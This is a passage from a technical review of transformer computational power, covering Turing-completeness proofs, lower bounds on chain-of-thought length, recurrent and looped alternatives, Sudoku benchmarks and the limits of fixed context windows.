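| 5 | Right, right, left, left | 1 | 0, from token 1 | 1, stop |

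The tape now holds 10, which is two in binary. If the machine later returned to cell 2, tokens 2 and 4 would both match that cell, but only token 4 would hold the current symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof therefore adds a small bonus for later positions to the attention score, which breaks the tie. The first operation uses the direction trick again. Attention averages the past moves, which gives the head's position divided by the number of tokens, and the direction does not depend on that divisor.

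The network in the proof differs from a real one in a few ways. It uses average-hard attention, and each position attends only to earlier positions, not itself. It can also select part of a vector before normalising it, which standard layer normalisation does not do.

A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine and imitate it. A transformer that simulates a universal machine can run any program in its prompt with no change to its weights. Theorists therefore call transformers with chain of thought Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Zhou and Lu trace the first proof to 2021 work by Jorge Pérez and colleagues. Early constructions needed numbers whose precision grew with the length of the computation. Later ones needed only logarithmic growth, and by 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang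 had a version in which the network's size and precision both stay fixed. Full Turing-completeness also requires that the number of steps not be fixed in advance, so in these models the computation ends when the network writes a special token. Whether the claim holds for a fixed context window is a separate question.

### From hard attention to softmax

Until late 2025, every proof that a single transformer could simulate any Turing machine relied on hard attention, while real language models use softmax. The difference matters because the proofs rely on distinguishing positions with nearly equal scores. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, an exact match scores 1. Comparing positions 3 and 4 gives 0.997, but comparing positions 1,000 and 1,001 gives a score about half a trillionth below 1. Hard attention picks the highest score however small its lead. Softmax would give the two positions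 almost equal weight and return a blend of their contents. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes softmax favor the highest score more strongly, but any fixed constant is too small once the text is long enough.

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, got around this by simulating a different machine. A counter machine has a finite number of states and a few counters, which hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds to or subtracts from the counters, and which instruction comes next depends on the state and on which counters are zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. For a transformer they have a great advantage, because no past step needs to be singled out. If the model writes one token per instruction, the current value of a counter is

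$$c = c_0 + \sum_{\rho} u_\rho \cdot \#\rho$$

where $c_0$ is the counter's starting value, $u_\rho$ is the amount that instruction $\rho$ adds to it, and $\#\rho$ is the number of times $\rho$ appears in the text so far. Softmax attention can compare such totals without any sharpening, since equal scores produce equal weights.

In the light-switch puzzle, the task is to decide whether the number of flips is even. The machine subtracts 2 while its counter is above zero and accepts if the counter reaches exactly zero. For six flips, the model writes "subtract" three times and then "accept". For five flips, the counter goes from 5 to 3, 1 and −1. No instruction applies at −1, so the model rejects the input.

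Counting alone, however, loses information about order. Jiang and colleagues prove that, without information about positions, their counting method cannot recognise palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. They solve this with a relative positional encoding, which adds a term to each attention score that depends on the two positions involved. For each letter in turn, the model writes filler tokens until the text's length, written in binary, marks the positions where that letter occurs in the input. For an input of 20 letters, the text has to grow to more than two million tokens before the simulation can start.

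The 2025 proof removed the main doubt about whether the earlier theorems applied to softmax, but its construction is extremely inefficient. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026), it needs a number of tokens exponential in the running time of the simulated Turing machine, and precision proportional to that time. The construction is also still partly idealised, since the attention scores include a factor of $\log n$ and some units in the feed-forward networks jump abruptly from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues also prove that an idealised training procedure would find a solution that works at every length, which bears on whether models can learn the steps.

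Brösamle and Eckstein make the number of tokens proportional to the number of machine steps again, but they no longer use one fixed network for computations of every length. The network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it has to handle, so squaring the permitted number of steps only about doubles both. The numbers passed between layers are always −1, 0 or 1, which keeps the scores far enough apart that moderate sharpening is enough. By their estimate, the 16-bit numbers common in practice would suffice for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas similar rounding can break the older constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. They also wrote software that converts a Turing machine into transformer weights, and checked the results on random machines.

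These theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. In each case, the theorists worked out the weights by hand or by program, without training. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train even on finite-state tasks, the easiest case covered here.

### Small networks trained with and without steps

Li and colleagues did train networks, in experiments that are now mainly of historical interest because the models were tiny. The networks had vectors of length 512, eight attention heads and a varying number of layers. Each one learned a single task from scratch, at a single input length, over a million training steps with 64 fresh examples in each. There were four tasks:

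- Modular addition: find the remainder when a sum is divided by 7 (or by 2, which is the light-switch puzzle). A single pass can do this in theory.
- Permutation composition: combine a list of rearrangements of five objects. This is the cups puzzle with arbitrary shuffles in place of swaps.
- Iterated squaring: square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Starting from 3 with the prime 11, the results are 9, 4, 5 and 3. Cryptographers rely on the conjecture that, under certain conditions, no parallel method is substantially faster than doing the squarings in turn.
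- Circuit evaluation: work out the output of a given logic circuit, a problem that is as hard as any in P.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of training. In the first, the network learned only from the final answer. In the second, it wrote out the partial results one by one and could read them back. Partial results also provide more information to learn from, so a third condition, called "hint", controlled for this. It trained the network to predict the same partial results at positions within the input, where it could not read its own predictions back.

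On permutation composition, networks without written steps were right about 20 per cent of the time at most settings, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only networks with written steps solved the task well. On iterated squaring, one layer was enough when the network could write out steps. On all three tasks that seem to need sequential work, written steps beat both other conditions, and the advantage was largest for networks with few layers. Networks in the hint condition received the same partial results, so the extra information can't account for the whole difference.

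These results agree with the theorems, as Li and colleagues say, but the theorems don't predict failure at any particular length, so some of the failures without written steps may come from training. The squaring task was also easier than the cryptographic problem it was based on, and Li and colleagues concede that it doesn't meet all the conditions of the conjecture. When the prime is known, a shortcut reduces the exponent before any squaring begins.

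Modular addition is the most informative of the four tasks. Shallow networks with hints did well on it at moderate lengths, but networks that wrote out steps did much better, especially on long inputs. Extra computational power can't explain that result, because a single pass is already powerful enough to solve the task. Writing out the partial sums seems to have made the task easier to learn, because each token then depends on one earlier result and one new number.

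Li and colleagues designed the written steps themselves, trained the networks on correct examples of them, and tested at the same lengths as in training. Their experiments therefore didn't test whether a network could devise its own steps or continue beyond the lengths it was trained on. To save computation, they scored a network on whether it predicted every token of a correct chain when given the tokens before it. This is a strict measure, because a network that passes would also write the whole chain correctly by itself.

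## How many steps are needed, and would another architecture need fewer?

The chain of thought for the cups puzzle has one row for every swap, so ten thousand swaps take ten thousand rows. Longer chains cost more money and take longer to generate. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that for several basic problems, no cleverer chain could cut ten thousand rows to a hundred, at least in a simplified transformer.

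### Why short chains fail

The simplified transformer uses unique-hard attention, so each attention head reads exactly one position, but the position it picks can depend on the whole input. For example, one head can check whether a million bits are all 1 in a single pass by attending to a 0 if there is one. In parity, the light-switch puzzle, the network has to decide whether the number of 1s among $N$ bits is even. The limit of one position per head doesn't by itself prove that this takes about $N$ steps.

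The actual proof fixes some of the input bits in advance so that the heads attend to them instead of the rest. A random choice of these bits has some chance of doing this, so a suitable choice exists. Most bits stay free, but every vector in the network now depends on at most $c$ of them, where $c$ does not grow with $N$. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, fixing about $cHL$ more bits settles the first token of the chain, whatever the other bits are. Repeating this for each token settles a chain of $T$ tokens, including the answer at its end, by fixing about $cHLT$ bits. If $T$ grows more slowly than $N$, a long enough input still has free bits. But flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the settled answer would be wrong for some inputs. $T$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to $N$.

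The same method gives bounds for three other problems, none of which depends on an unproved assumption such as TC0 being smaller than NC1.

| Problem | Tokens needed grow at least like | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | The running parity after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two $N$-digit binary numbers | $N$ | About $N \log N$ tokens for the whole product, using the Fourier transform |
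| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | The lower half of the numbers, in order |
| Whether a route exists in a network of $V$ points and $E$ one-way streets | $E \log V$ | A search outwards from the start |

The number of steps can depend as much on how the model writes them as on how hard the problem is. For $N$-digit numbers, the long multiplication taught in school takes about $N^2$ steps, while a faster method might take about $N \log N$. With a thousand digits, that is about a million steps compared with ten thousand.

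Amiri and colleagues found that, in this model, a finite-state process needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the length of the input. Tracking the cups is outside AC0, so it needs a proportional number. A language model could still reduce that number by a constant factor, for instance by writing a row after every third swap. In tests on parity with up to 500 bits, small networks succeeded when they wrote about every third running total, but not when they skipped many more.

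The weak point of these results is that they assume hard attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so a softmax transformer might in theory solve them with no chain. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of single passes with the behaviour of trained networks. Theories that assume hard attention predicted that majority would be difficult, but small transformers learned it and still succeeded on inputs longer than those in training. The networks failed at parity even on their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to a difficulty in training. The step bounds may therefore predict the difficulty of parity in practice without correctly explaining it. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would allow much shorter chains that transformers can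 also learn.

Filler tokens, such as the row of dots in Wei's experiment, help much less than written intermediate results. In the hard-attention model, the number of dots needed to solve parity grows faster than any polynomial in $N$. With softmax attention, a network given polynomially many dots is still limited to TC0, though the extra positions let it do more work in parallel, which can help with some tasks.

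### One long chain or many short ones

A company could also use its tokens on many separate chains and take a vote among their answers, which is faster because the chains can all run at once. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied when this works. In their task, the model is given a list of connections between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination is connected to the start.

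If every chain has the same fixed length regardless of the network's size, a TC0 circuit can simulate polynomially many chains in parallel and count their votes with majority gates, so the whole procedure stays within TC0. If TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, these short chains together do hardly better than guessing. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the task by searching outwards from the starting point.

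To study chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler model that looks up the neighbours of one point at each step. When the points form two separate paths of length $L$ with scrambled labels, a chain that makes at most $(L-2)/2$ lookups is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote among a billion such chains.

A harder design has a row of $d$ stages, each with a short route of length $l$ and a long one of length $2l$ to the next junction. The chain can't tell which is which without following them. If it picks at random, it covers about $1.5\,ld$ on average, and for a tighter budget the odds worsen exponentially with $d$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a chain limited to $(1-\delta)\,1.5\,ld$ lookups is right with probability at most

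$$\frac{1}{2} + e^{-\frac{3}{4}\delta^2 d}$$

With 120 stages and a budget of $ld$, the length of the shortest path, a single chain's chance of being right is less than 0.005 percentage points above one half. A majority vote would need more than 20 million such chains to be right two times in three. Another part of the same theorem shows that a single chain with a budget about 2.7 times as large succeeds more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

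The exponential gap holds only for the lookup model, and the argument for treating transformers this way is heuristic. But experiments support the general pattern. Both a small transformer trained on the task and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, had a range of chain lengths in which slightly shorter chains needed far more votes to compensate. Long chains take more computation per token because attention processes all the earlier tokens. Parallel short chains are therefore more efficient when each has a reasonable chance of success.

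### When is a limit architectural?

Some problems need impossibly long chains on any machine. By the upper bound from the previous section, an ordinary computer can run a transformer that writes $t$ tokens in roughly $t^2$ steps. If the fastest algorithm for a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, the chain needs at least about $2^{n/2}$ tokens, which is about a million billion when $n$ is 100. Deciding which player can force a win in chess is known to take exponential time as the board grows. Sudoku on ever larger grids is NP-hard, and most theorists believe that such problems take more than polynomial time. A different neural network wouldn't help, because it would run on the same computers.

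It makes sense to call a limit architectural only if another design avoids it with comparable resources. The obvious candidate is a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, called its state, after each one. Its state can hold the current row of cups. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, note that a recurrent network of constant size can track five objects through a list of any length without writing anything. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this single-pass limit therefore comes from the transformer's architecture. But the recurrent network still goes through the swaps one after another, so it removes the need to write the steps down without reducing their number. It also gives up the parallel training that made transformers successful.

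State-space models, such as Mamba, are designed to keep both advantages. They have a state like a recurrent network's, but restrict how it can change so that hardware can process all positions of a text at once. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, who introduced the coin-trading version of the cups, proved that common forms of these models are also inside TC0, which is why they call the state an "illusion" in their paper's title. This result fits the earlier suggestion that parallel training itself imposes the limit. Amiri and colleagues mention that some newer variants can handle parity.

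Recurrent networks also have a limit that transformers lack. A model might read a long list of names and telephone numbers, then have to give the number for one name. A transformer of constant size can look up the number directly. A recurrent network's state has a fixed size and can't hold the whole list, so the network loses some entries before the name appears. Faye had the same problem in the communication argument. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that written steps do not solve it, because the model can't recover what its state has already lost. Their result covers Mamba and most other modern recurrent designs.

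In the idealised setting of these theorems, purely recurrent networks have a hard ceiling below that of ordinary computers, but transformers with chain of thought do not. Wen and colleagues showed that adding just one transformer layer to the end of a recurrent network lets it solve every problem in P by writing out steps. They also trained small models to decide whether a network of points forms a tree. Mamba's accuracy with written steps fell quickly as the number of points rose from 16 to 64, but all the models were almost perfect when they could search the input.

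### Three ways to pay for the same problem

Yehudai and colleagues compared a deep transformer, a recurrent network and a shallow transformer with chain of thought on questions that break down into a tree of smaller questions. One example is "Among all US states, which one's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" We first need to find the highest mountain in every state, which we can do in any order or all at once. In the formal version, every point in the tree has a vector, and the answer at a point is whichever of the answers below it has the largest inner product with that vector. Evaluating logical formulas is a special case, so the task is at least as hard as anything in NC1.

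For a balanced tree with $n$ points, the three solutions compare as follows. The last column gives rough figures for $n = 1{,}000$.

| Approach | What has to grow with $n$ | Stages that must run in order | With 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep transformer | Layers, like $\log n$ | About $\log n$ | 10 layers |
| Recurrent network | Memory, like $\log n$ at best and $n$ at worst | About $n$ | 1,000 updates, storing about 10 results |
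| Two-layer transformer with chain of thought | Written tokens, like $n$ | About $n$ | 1,000 tokens |

The deep transformer uses one layer to answer all the questions at each level of the tree, moving up a level each time. The chain of thought answers the same questions one token at a time. An earlier construction for arithmetic, by Guhao Feng and colleagues, rewrites the whole expression after each operation, which takes about half a million tokens for 1,000 symbols. But it reads ordinary expressions from left to right, while Yehudai and colleagues give the network the tree's structure along with the input.

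The recurrent network's memory depends on the order in which the questions arrive. While it works on one branch, it has to hold the result of any branch it has finished. It should therefore start with the branch that needs more memory. If the two branches below a point need $a$ and $b$ stored results, with $a \ge b$, the point itself needs

$$\max(a,\ b+1)$$

This exceeds $a$ only when the two branches need the same amount, so each extra stored result requires a tree at least twice as large. The total therefore stays at or below $\log_2 n$. In a bad order, the state needs a number of bits proportional to $n$.

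Yehudai and colleagues conclude that none of the three designs is best overall. Their theorems do show one practical difference, which is that any model can write more tokens for a new question, but no one can add layers or enlarge its state each time. It isn't known whether the chain could be much shorter than $n$, but a logarithmic number of tokens would not be enough if TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Loops and hidden vectors

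A looped transformer can also do more work on a longer problem without any new weights, because it runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares such a network with an ordinary one on lists of swaps. If $E(x)$ is the input and $F$ is the shared block of layers, the looped network computes

$$H_0 = 0, \qquad H_k = F\big(H_{k-1} + E(x)\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

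In training, $K$ equals the number of swaps, so a longer list gets more loops. This sets only how many loops are available, and the model need not handle one swap per loop. The pairing method from the first section would need about ten loops for 1,000 swaps, while a chain of thought writes 1,000 rows.

Loops can save even more steps on graphs. The network can record which points are within one connection of each other, then combine these records to find all pairs within two connections, then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover a path of 1,000 connections. The network needs room to store a result for every pair of points, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the path's length.

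This is the best case for an architecture that needs fewer steps than written reasoning, and it works because these problems have fast parallel algorithms. Theorists know of no such algorithm for evaluating an arbitrary circuit, and most believe that none exists. For a circuit that is one long chain of gates, a looped transformer would probably need as many loops as an ordinary transformer needs tokens, up to a constant factor. It still wouldn't have to write out those tokens, and Zhou and Lu study how to move a chain of thought into the loops.

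In another form of latent reasoning, the model feeds a vector from its last layer back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. A token carries about 17 bits, while a vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. A vector could therefore hold several candidate answers at once, whereas a chain of text usually has to try them in turn. However, nobody can read the reasoning in this form.

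### Sudoku-Extreme

The most widely repeated evidence that latent reasoning succeeds where reasoning in text fails comes from Sudoku. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with two nested loops, and a set of difficult puzzles called Sudoku-Extreme. HRM solved more than half of the puzzles, while three reasoning models of the time, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, solved none.

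TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* presents the zeros as evidence of a structural limit in transformers. It is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Pathway, which sells a competing architecture. Pathway (2026) claims a score of 97.4 per cent for its own model. The zeros also appear in research papers, but these aren't necessarily independent results. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), for instance, takes its figures for the reasoning models from the original papers.

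The comparison was between models trained on Sudoku and general-purpose reasoning models. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, tested the released versions of HRM and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both had trained on 1,000 puzzles from the same collection, along with variants made by rotating the grid, swapping digits or making similar changes. The reasoning models had only a prompt. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tried HRM and TRM on much easier four-by-four puzzles, and neither solved any. They had learned to solve nine-by-nine grids without learning the rules of Sudoku in a form they could apply elsewhere.

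| System | Training on Sudoku-Extreme | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million weights | 1,000 puzzles and variants | 55.4% |
| TRM, 5 million weights | 1,000 puzzles and variants | 79.5% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer, 0.8 million weights | 1,000 puzzles and variants | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly | Fine-tuned on solutions | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, updating the puzzle repeatedly | Fine-tuned on intermediate states | 64.4% |
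| o3-mini, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 | None, prompt only | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | None, prompt only | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | None, prompt only | 68% |

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two rows for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, which come from *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026). The same pretrained transformer failed almost completely when it had to give the solution at once, but solved most puzzles after learning to improve a partial solution step by step. So repetition matters, but it doesn't require a new kind of network. The Lattice Deduction Transformer is also a transformer. It runs four layers 16 times, removes digits it has ruled out, guesses when it gets stuck, and starts again if it finds a contradiction. When it ran the layers only once, its score fell to 48 per cent.

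*Generative Recursive Reasoning* goes too far when it concludes from scores like these that single-pass models can't solve such puzzles "regardless of capacity". The grids have a fixed size, so a large enough network could solve them all in one pass. The scores show only that networks of the sizes tested did not learn to solve them.

TechRadar also argues that language models can't go back on a wrong guess without putting every step into words. But a chain of thought is meant to put steps into words, and a search with dead ends can be written out like any other computation. Brösamle and Eckstein recorded a solver's work on Sudoku-Extreme as text, with one line for each cell and its remaining digits, and a special mark for each contradiction. Length may have been a problem for the models tested in 2025. The "8K" label on Claude 3.7's score suggests a limit of about 8,000 tokens of reasoning,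 which would leave little room for wrong guesses.

Prompts can also forbid the method that a puzzle calls for. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), three reasoning models solved none of ten Sudokus, but the prompt prohibited using or simulating backtracking. Conversely, a model with access to software can write and run a short solver, as TechRadar acknowledges. Its score then reflects its programming more than its own search.

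In April 2026 the leading language models still scored zero when Davis and colleagues tested them without any training on the puzzles. By October, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 68 per cent of a small sample of 50. These scores are evidence against an architectural limit only if the models ran no code and are still transformers, as their predecessors were. If so, the zeros reflected the training and reasoning budgets of particular models. The specialist models still need far less computing power to train. The Lattice Deduction Transformer trained for 13 minutes on one graphics processor and gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts.

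## What can a model with a fixed memory compute?

The proofs that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete assume that the model can access all the text it has generated, however long that text grows. No deployed model can do this, because its context window has a fixed size. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most of these proofs therefore describe a family of ever larger models rather than any single model that people use.

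### One model or a family of models

A machine can be Turing-complete only if it accepts inputs of any length. Cui and colleagues reviewed 14 papers that simulate Turing machines or similar computers with transformers. All 14 let the window grow with the length of the input or the computation, and all but two also let the numerical precision grow or assumed exact arithmetic. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, for example, a machine that takes $t$ steps on an input of $n$ tokens needs a window of $n + t$ tokens and about $\log(n+t)$ bits of precision.

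Cui and colleagues compare this with a family of circuits, where nobody would call any single circuit universal. The comparison fits Li and colleagues' construction, which needs a new network for each input length. It fits Merrill and Sabharwal's less well, because their construction keeps the same weights and enlarges only the window and precision, which is more like running one program on computers with increasing memory.

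Some growth with input length is probably unavoidable. According to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), if precision is fixed and each position has its own vector, generally no single transformer works for all input lengths.

### The model, the decoding rule and the context manager

To describe a deployed model, Cui and colleagues define a system with three fixed parts:

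- $T$, the transformer, which takes a window of $N$ tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token.
- $D$, the decoding rule, which picks the next token, for example the most probable one.
- $C$, the context manager, which stores a string of tokens $r$ and decides which of them go into the window.

The stored string starts out as the input. At each step $t$, the manager fills the window, the model produces a token, and the manager updates the string:

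$$w_t = C_w(r_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = D(T(w_t)), \qquad r_{t+1} = C_r(x_{t+1},\, r_t)$$

Only $r$ can grow, so what the system can compute depends heavily on what $C$ can do with it. If $C$ could run Python programs, the system would be Turing-complete even with a useless transformer. Cui and colleagues therefore first consider managers limited to simple operations, such as moving a few tokens to or from the ends of a queue.

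### Summarising the history

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have a command that compresses a long conversation. When the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary that replaces the text. A system can similarly handle an input that is too long by reading as much as fits, summarising it, and reading the next part alongside the summary.

This gives the system a constant amount of memory. The weights don't change while the model runs, and the model can recompute everything else from the tokens in the window, so the window holds all that the system retains of the text it has read. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the window has at most about $V^N$ possible contents. The system reads the rest of the input only once, from left to right. It is therefore a finite-state machine and can decide only regular languages.

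A model with a fixed memory can't tell, for all lengths, whether two strings separated by a # sign are the same. If the first string is long enough, there are more possible strings than possible window contents, so two different strings, $a$ and $b$, must leave the same contents in the window. The model then treats "$a$ # $a$" and "$b$ # $a$" identically, so it gets one of them wrong. Similar arguments rule out recognising palindromes, and checking a binary addition when the three numbers come one after another.

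The five cups don't cause this problem, because a summary that gives their current order is enough to continue. A summarising system can therefore in principle track the cups through a list of any length, which a single pass can't do if TC0 and NC1 differ. String comparison, by contrast, needs hardly any depth, because a circuit can compare all the matching positions at once, but it needs enough memory to hold the first string.

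### Appending to a queue

Alternatively, the manager can keep the whole text in a queue and show the model only the first $N$ tokens. At each step the model writes one token, which goes to the back of the queue, and the manager removes the token at the front. The queue stays the same length, so the system's memory is proportional to the length of the input.

That is enough to do everything a Turing machine can do with the same amount of memory, even with a window of two tokens. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fixed rule for turning pairs of symbols into single symbols can operate such a queue. Cui and colleagues add a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that can carry out any such rule. The queue works like a tape whose ends are joined. The model rewrites each cell as it passes through the window, using that cell and the next. This is slow, since moving the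 Turing machine's head by one cell can take a full lap of the queue, but the system can compare strings of any length.

Its memory still can't exceed the length of the input. If the model can write two tokens for each one that the manager removes, the queue can grow. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that this version is Turing-complete.

### Reading and writing outside storage

Many current systems can also save text outside the window and fetch it later. In 2023 Schuurmans argued that a fixed language model with readable and writable storage is Turing-complete. The storage serves as the Turing machine's tape, and the model only has to apply the machine's rules one step at a time. Cui and colleagues note that Schuurmans tested a real model on each kind of step but did not prove how a transformer would carry them out.

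| What happens to text that doesn't fit | Memory | What the system can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises it | Constant | At most the regular languages |
| It waits in a queue; one token in, one out | Proportional to the input | Everything a computer can decide with that much memory |
| It waits in a queue; up to two tokens in, one out | No limit | Everything a computer can decide |
| The system can write it to storage and read it back | No limit | Everything a computer can decide |

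Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a system's computational power more than the transformer does. This is true of the classes in the table, but those classes reflect only how memory grows with the input. A tiny transformer with a two-token window belongs in the same class as GPT-6 Astra if both use the same queue, although their performance would differ enormously on any real task. The constant-memory result also applies only to summarising on its own. A coding assistant that can save notes to a file and reread them has another kind of memory.

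### How much fits in a window?

Suppose a model has a window of one million tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000. Each token can carry $\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6$ bits, so the full window holds about 17.6 million bits, or 2.2 megabytes. That is about 3.4 times the 640 kilobytes available to programs on early IBM PCs.

The number of possible window contents is about $2^{17{,}600{,}000}$, which has 5.3 million digits. Cui and colleagues point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the workspace, so larger models can recognize more complex regular languages. The memory argument doesn't rule out a model correctly comparing any two strings that fit in the window together.

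Summaries hold much less information. If the model compresses its history to 2,000 tokens, it keeps at most about 35,000 bits, or 4.4 kilobytes. After summarising a random string of 3,000 tokens this way, a system can't reliably check whether a second string matches it. Ordinary prose loses less because much of it is predictable.

### Every computer has a finite memory

One can reply to Cui and colleagues that a laptop's memory is finite too. Strictly speaking, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and no other storage can decide only regular languages, but people don't conclude from this that it can't compare files. If the objection were that language models belong to a lower computational class than real computers, this reply would defeat it, because the same argument puts both in the same class.

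The laptop and the transformer still differ. The laptop has about 7,000 times as much memory as the million-token window. More importantly, we can add a disk to a laptop without changing its processor or its programs, which is why a Turing machine with an endless tape is a useful model of it. A transformer's window is much harder to extend, because its designers set the length and a longer window usually takes more training. The closest equivalent to adding a disk is giving the model outside storage, but that changes the context manager, as Cui and colleagues say.

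The reply therefore works for a language model with storage, but not for a transformer on its own. It also does not contradict their reading of the theorems. A proof in which the window grows shows how much memory a problem needs, but not whether a particular model has that much.

### Long computations in a small window

A model with a fixed memory can still carry out a long computation. In an ordinary chain of thought, every step stays in the window, so the window must be as long as the whole computation. Brösamle and Eckstein also study summarised chains, in which the model regularly writes out the current state of the Turing machine it is simulating, including everything on the tape, and continues from that alone. The window then only needs to be about as long as the used part of the tape. Ignoring constant factors, simulating a machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 cells of tape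 requires a window of thousands of tokens instead of millions.

In the proof, the model writes about as many steps between summaries as there are tokens in a summary. If it summarised after every step, it would use nearly all its tokens to copy the tape, and if it summarised much less often, it would need a bigger window to hold the steps.

This theorem is compatible with the constant-memory result. Each summary contains the whole tape, so a problem that needs more tape needs a longer window, and the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the window's length. With any fixed window, the system has only constant memory.

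Sudoku suits this method because the grid and the list of guesses take up a similar amount of space whether the search is short or long. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a solver that backtracks from wrong guesses, with a summary after every 512 tokens of work. A 12-layer model that was trained only on puzzles needing at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one million and nine million tokens each, hundreds or thousands of times the training maximum.

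A small, six-layer model learned the summarised method well, but when trained on ordinary chains of thought up to 16,384 tokens long, it failed on many puzzles, even ones well below that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This agrees with Brösamle and Eckstein's theory, which predicts that longer contexts need a larger network, not more precise arithmetic. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the model learned from correct steps supplied by a solver.

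### When the window never fills up

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach another negative result in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They assume the model can attend to its entire text, however long, but calculates with a fixed number of digits. No such transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought.

In the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, each extra "+1" changes the answer. But in a long enough sum, the rounded position signals start to repeat, and some attention weights become so small that they round to zero. The model eventually can't distinguish sums with different answers.

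Exact arithmetic removes the rounding but not the averaging. If an input has $n$ tokens and we change one of them, other than the last, the scores that a transformer with $L$ layers gives to the next token change by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the network but not on $n$. This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, whereas changing one digit of a sum still changes the answer. On long enough inputs the network therefore can't keep the right token ahead of the others by any fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues also prove that, if each input has only a small number of permitted chains of thought, training with some randomness has zero probability of finding weights that work at every length. They leave open whether an exact transformer could be Turing-complete without such restrictions.

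For a network with 32 layers, the fraction in the formula doesn't fall permanently below 1 until the length $n$ is about $10^{68}$. Unless $C$ is extremely small, the bound doesn't restrict what a real model can compute on any text it will read.

Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent can be Turing-complete with finite precision. Their agent has one transformer that decides whether to continue, another that carries out each step, a memory, and simple tools that move text between them. It needs about one cycle for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. The agent divides the work as in Schuurmans's argument, and the proof constructs the transformers explicitly.

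They also compared a single model with an agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. The single model could write out its reasoning but had to answer in one response. In the agent, a language model chose the next operation, a tool fetched the two numbers, the language model calculated the result, and another tool wrote it into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes less accurate than the single model.

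An expression with 30 operations fits easily into any of these models' context windows, so lack of memory can't explain the single model's failures. The agent probably does better because its tools copy the expression without mistakes and it handles one small calculation at a time. The experiment is evidence about reliability, and it doesn't test the theorem about inputs of unlimited length.

### Which outputs can a prompt elicit?

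In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) call a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce exactly that sequence when it always picks the most probable next token. The prompt can consist of any vectors, including ones that don't correspond to real tokens.

The argument is again one of counting. If a vector has $d$ numbers, each no larger than $r$, and the model can't distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$, then prompts of $m$ vectors can lead to at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ different outputs. There are $V^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens. Some of them must therefore be inaccessible when

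$$n > m \cdot d\,\frac{\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

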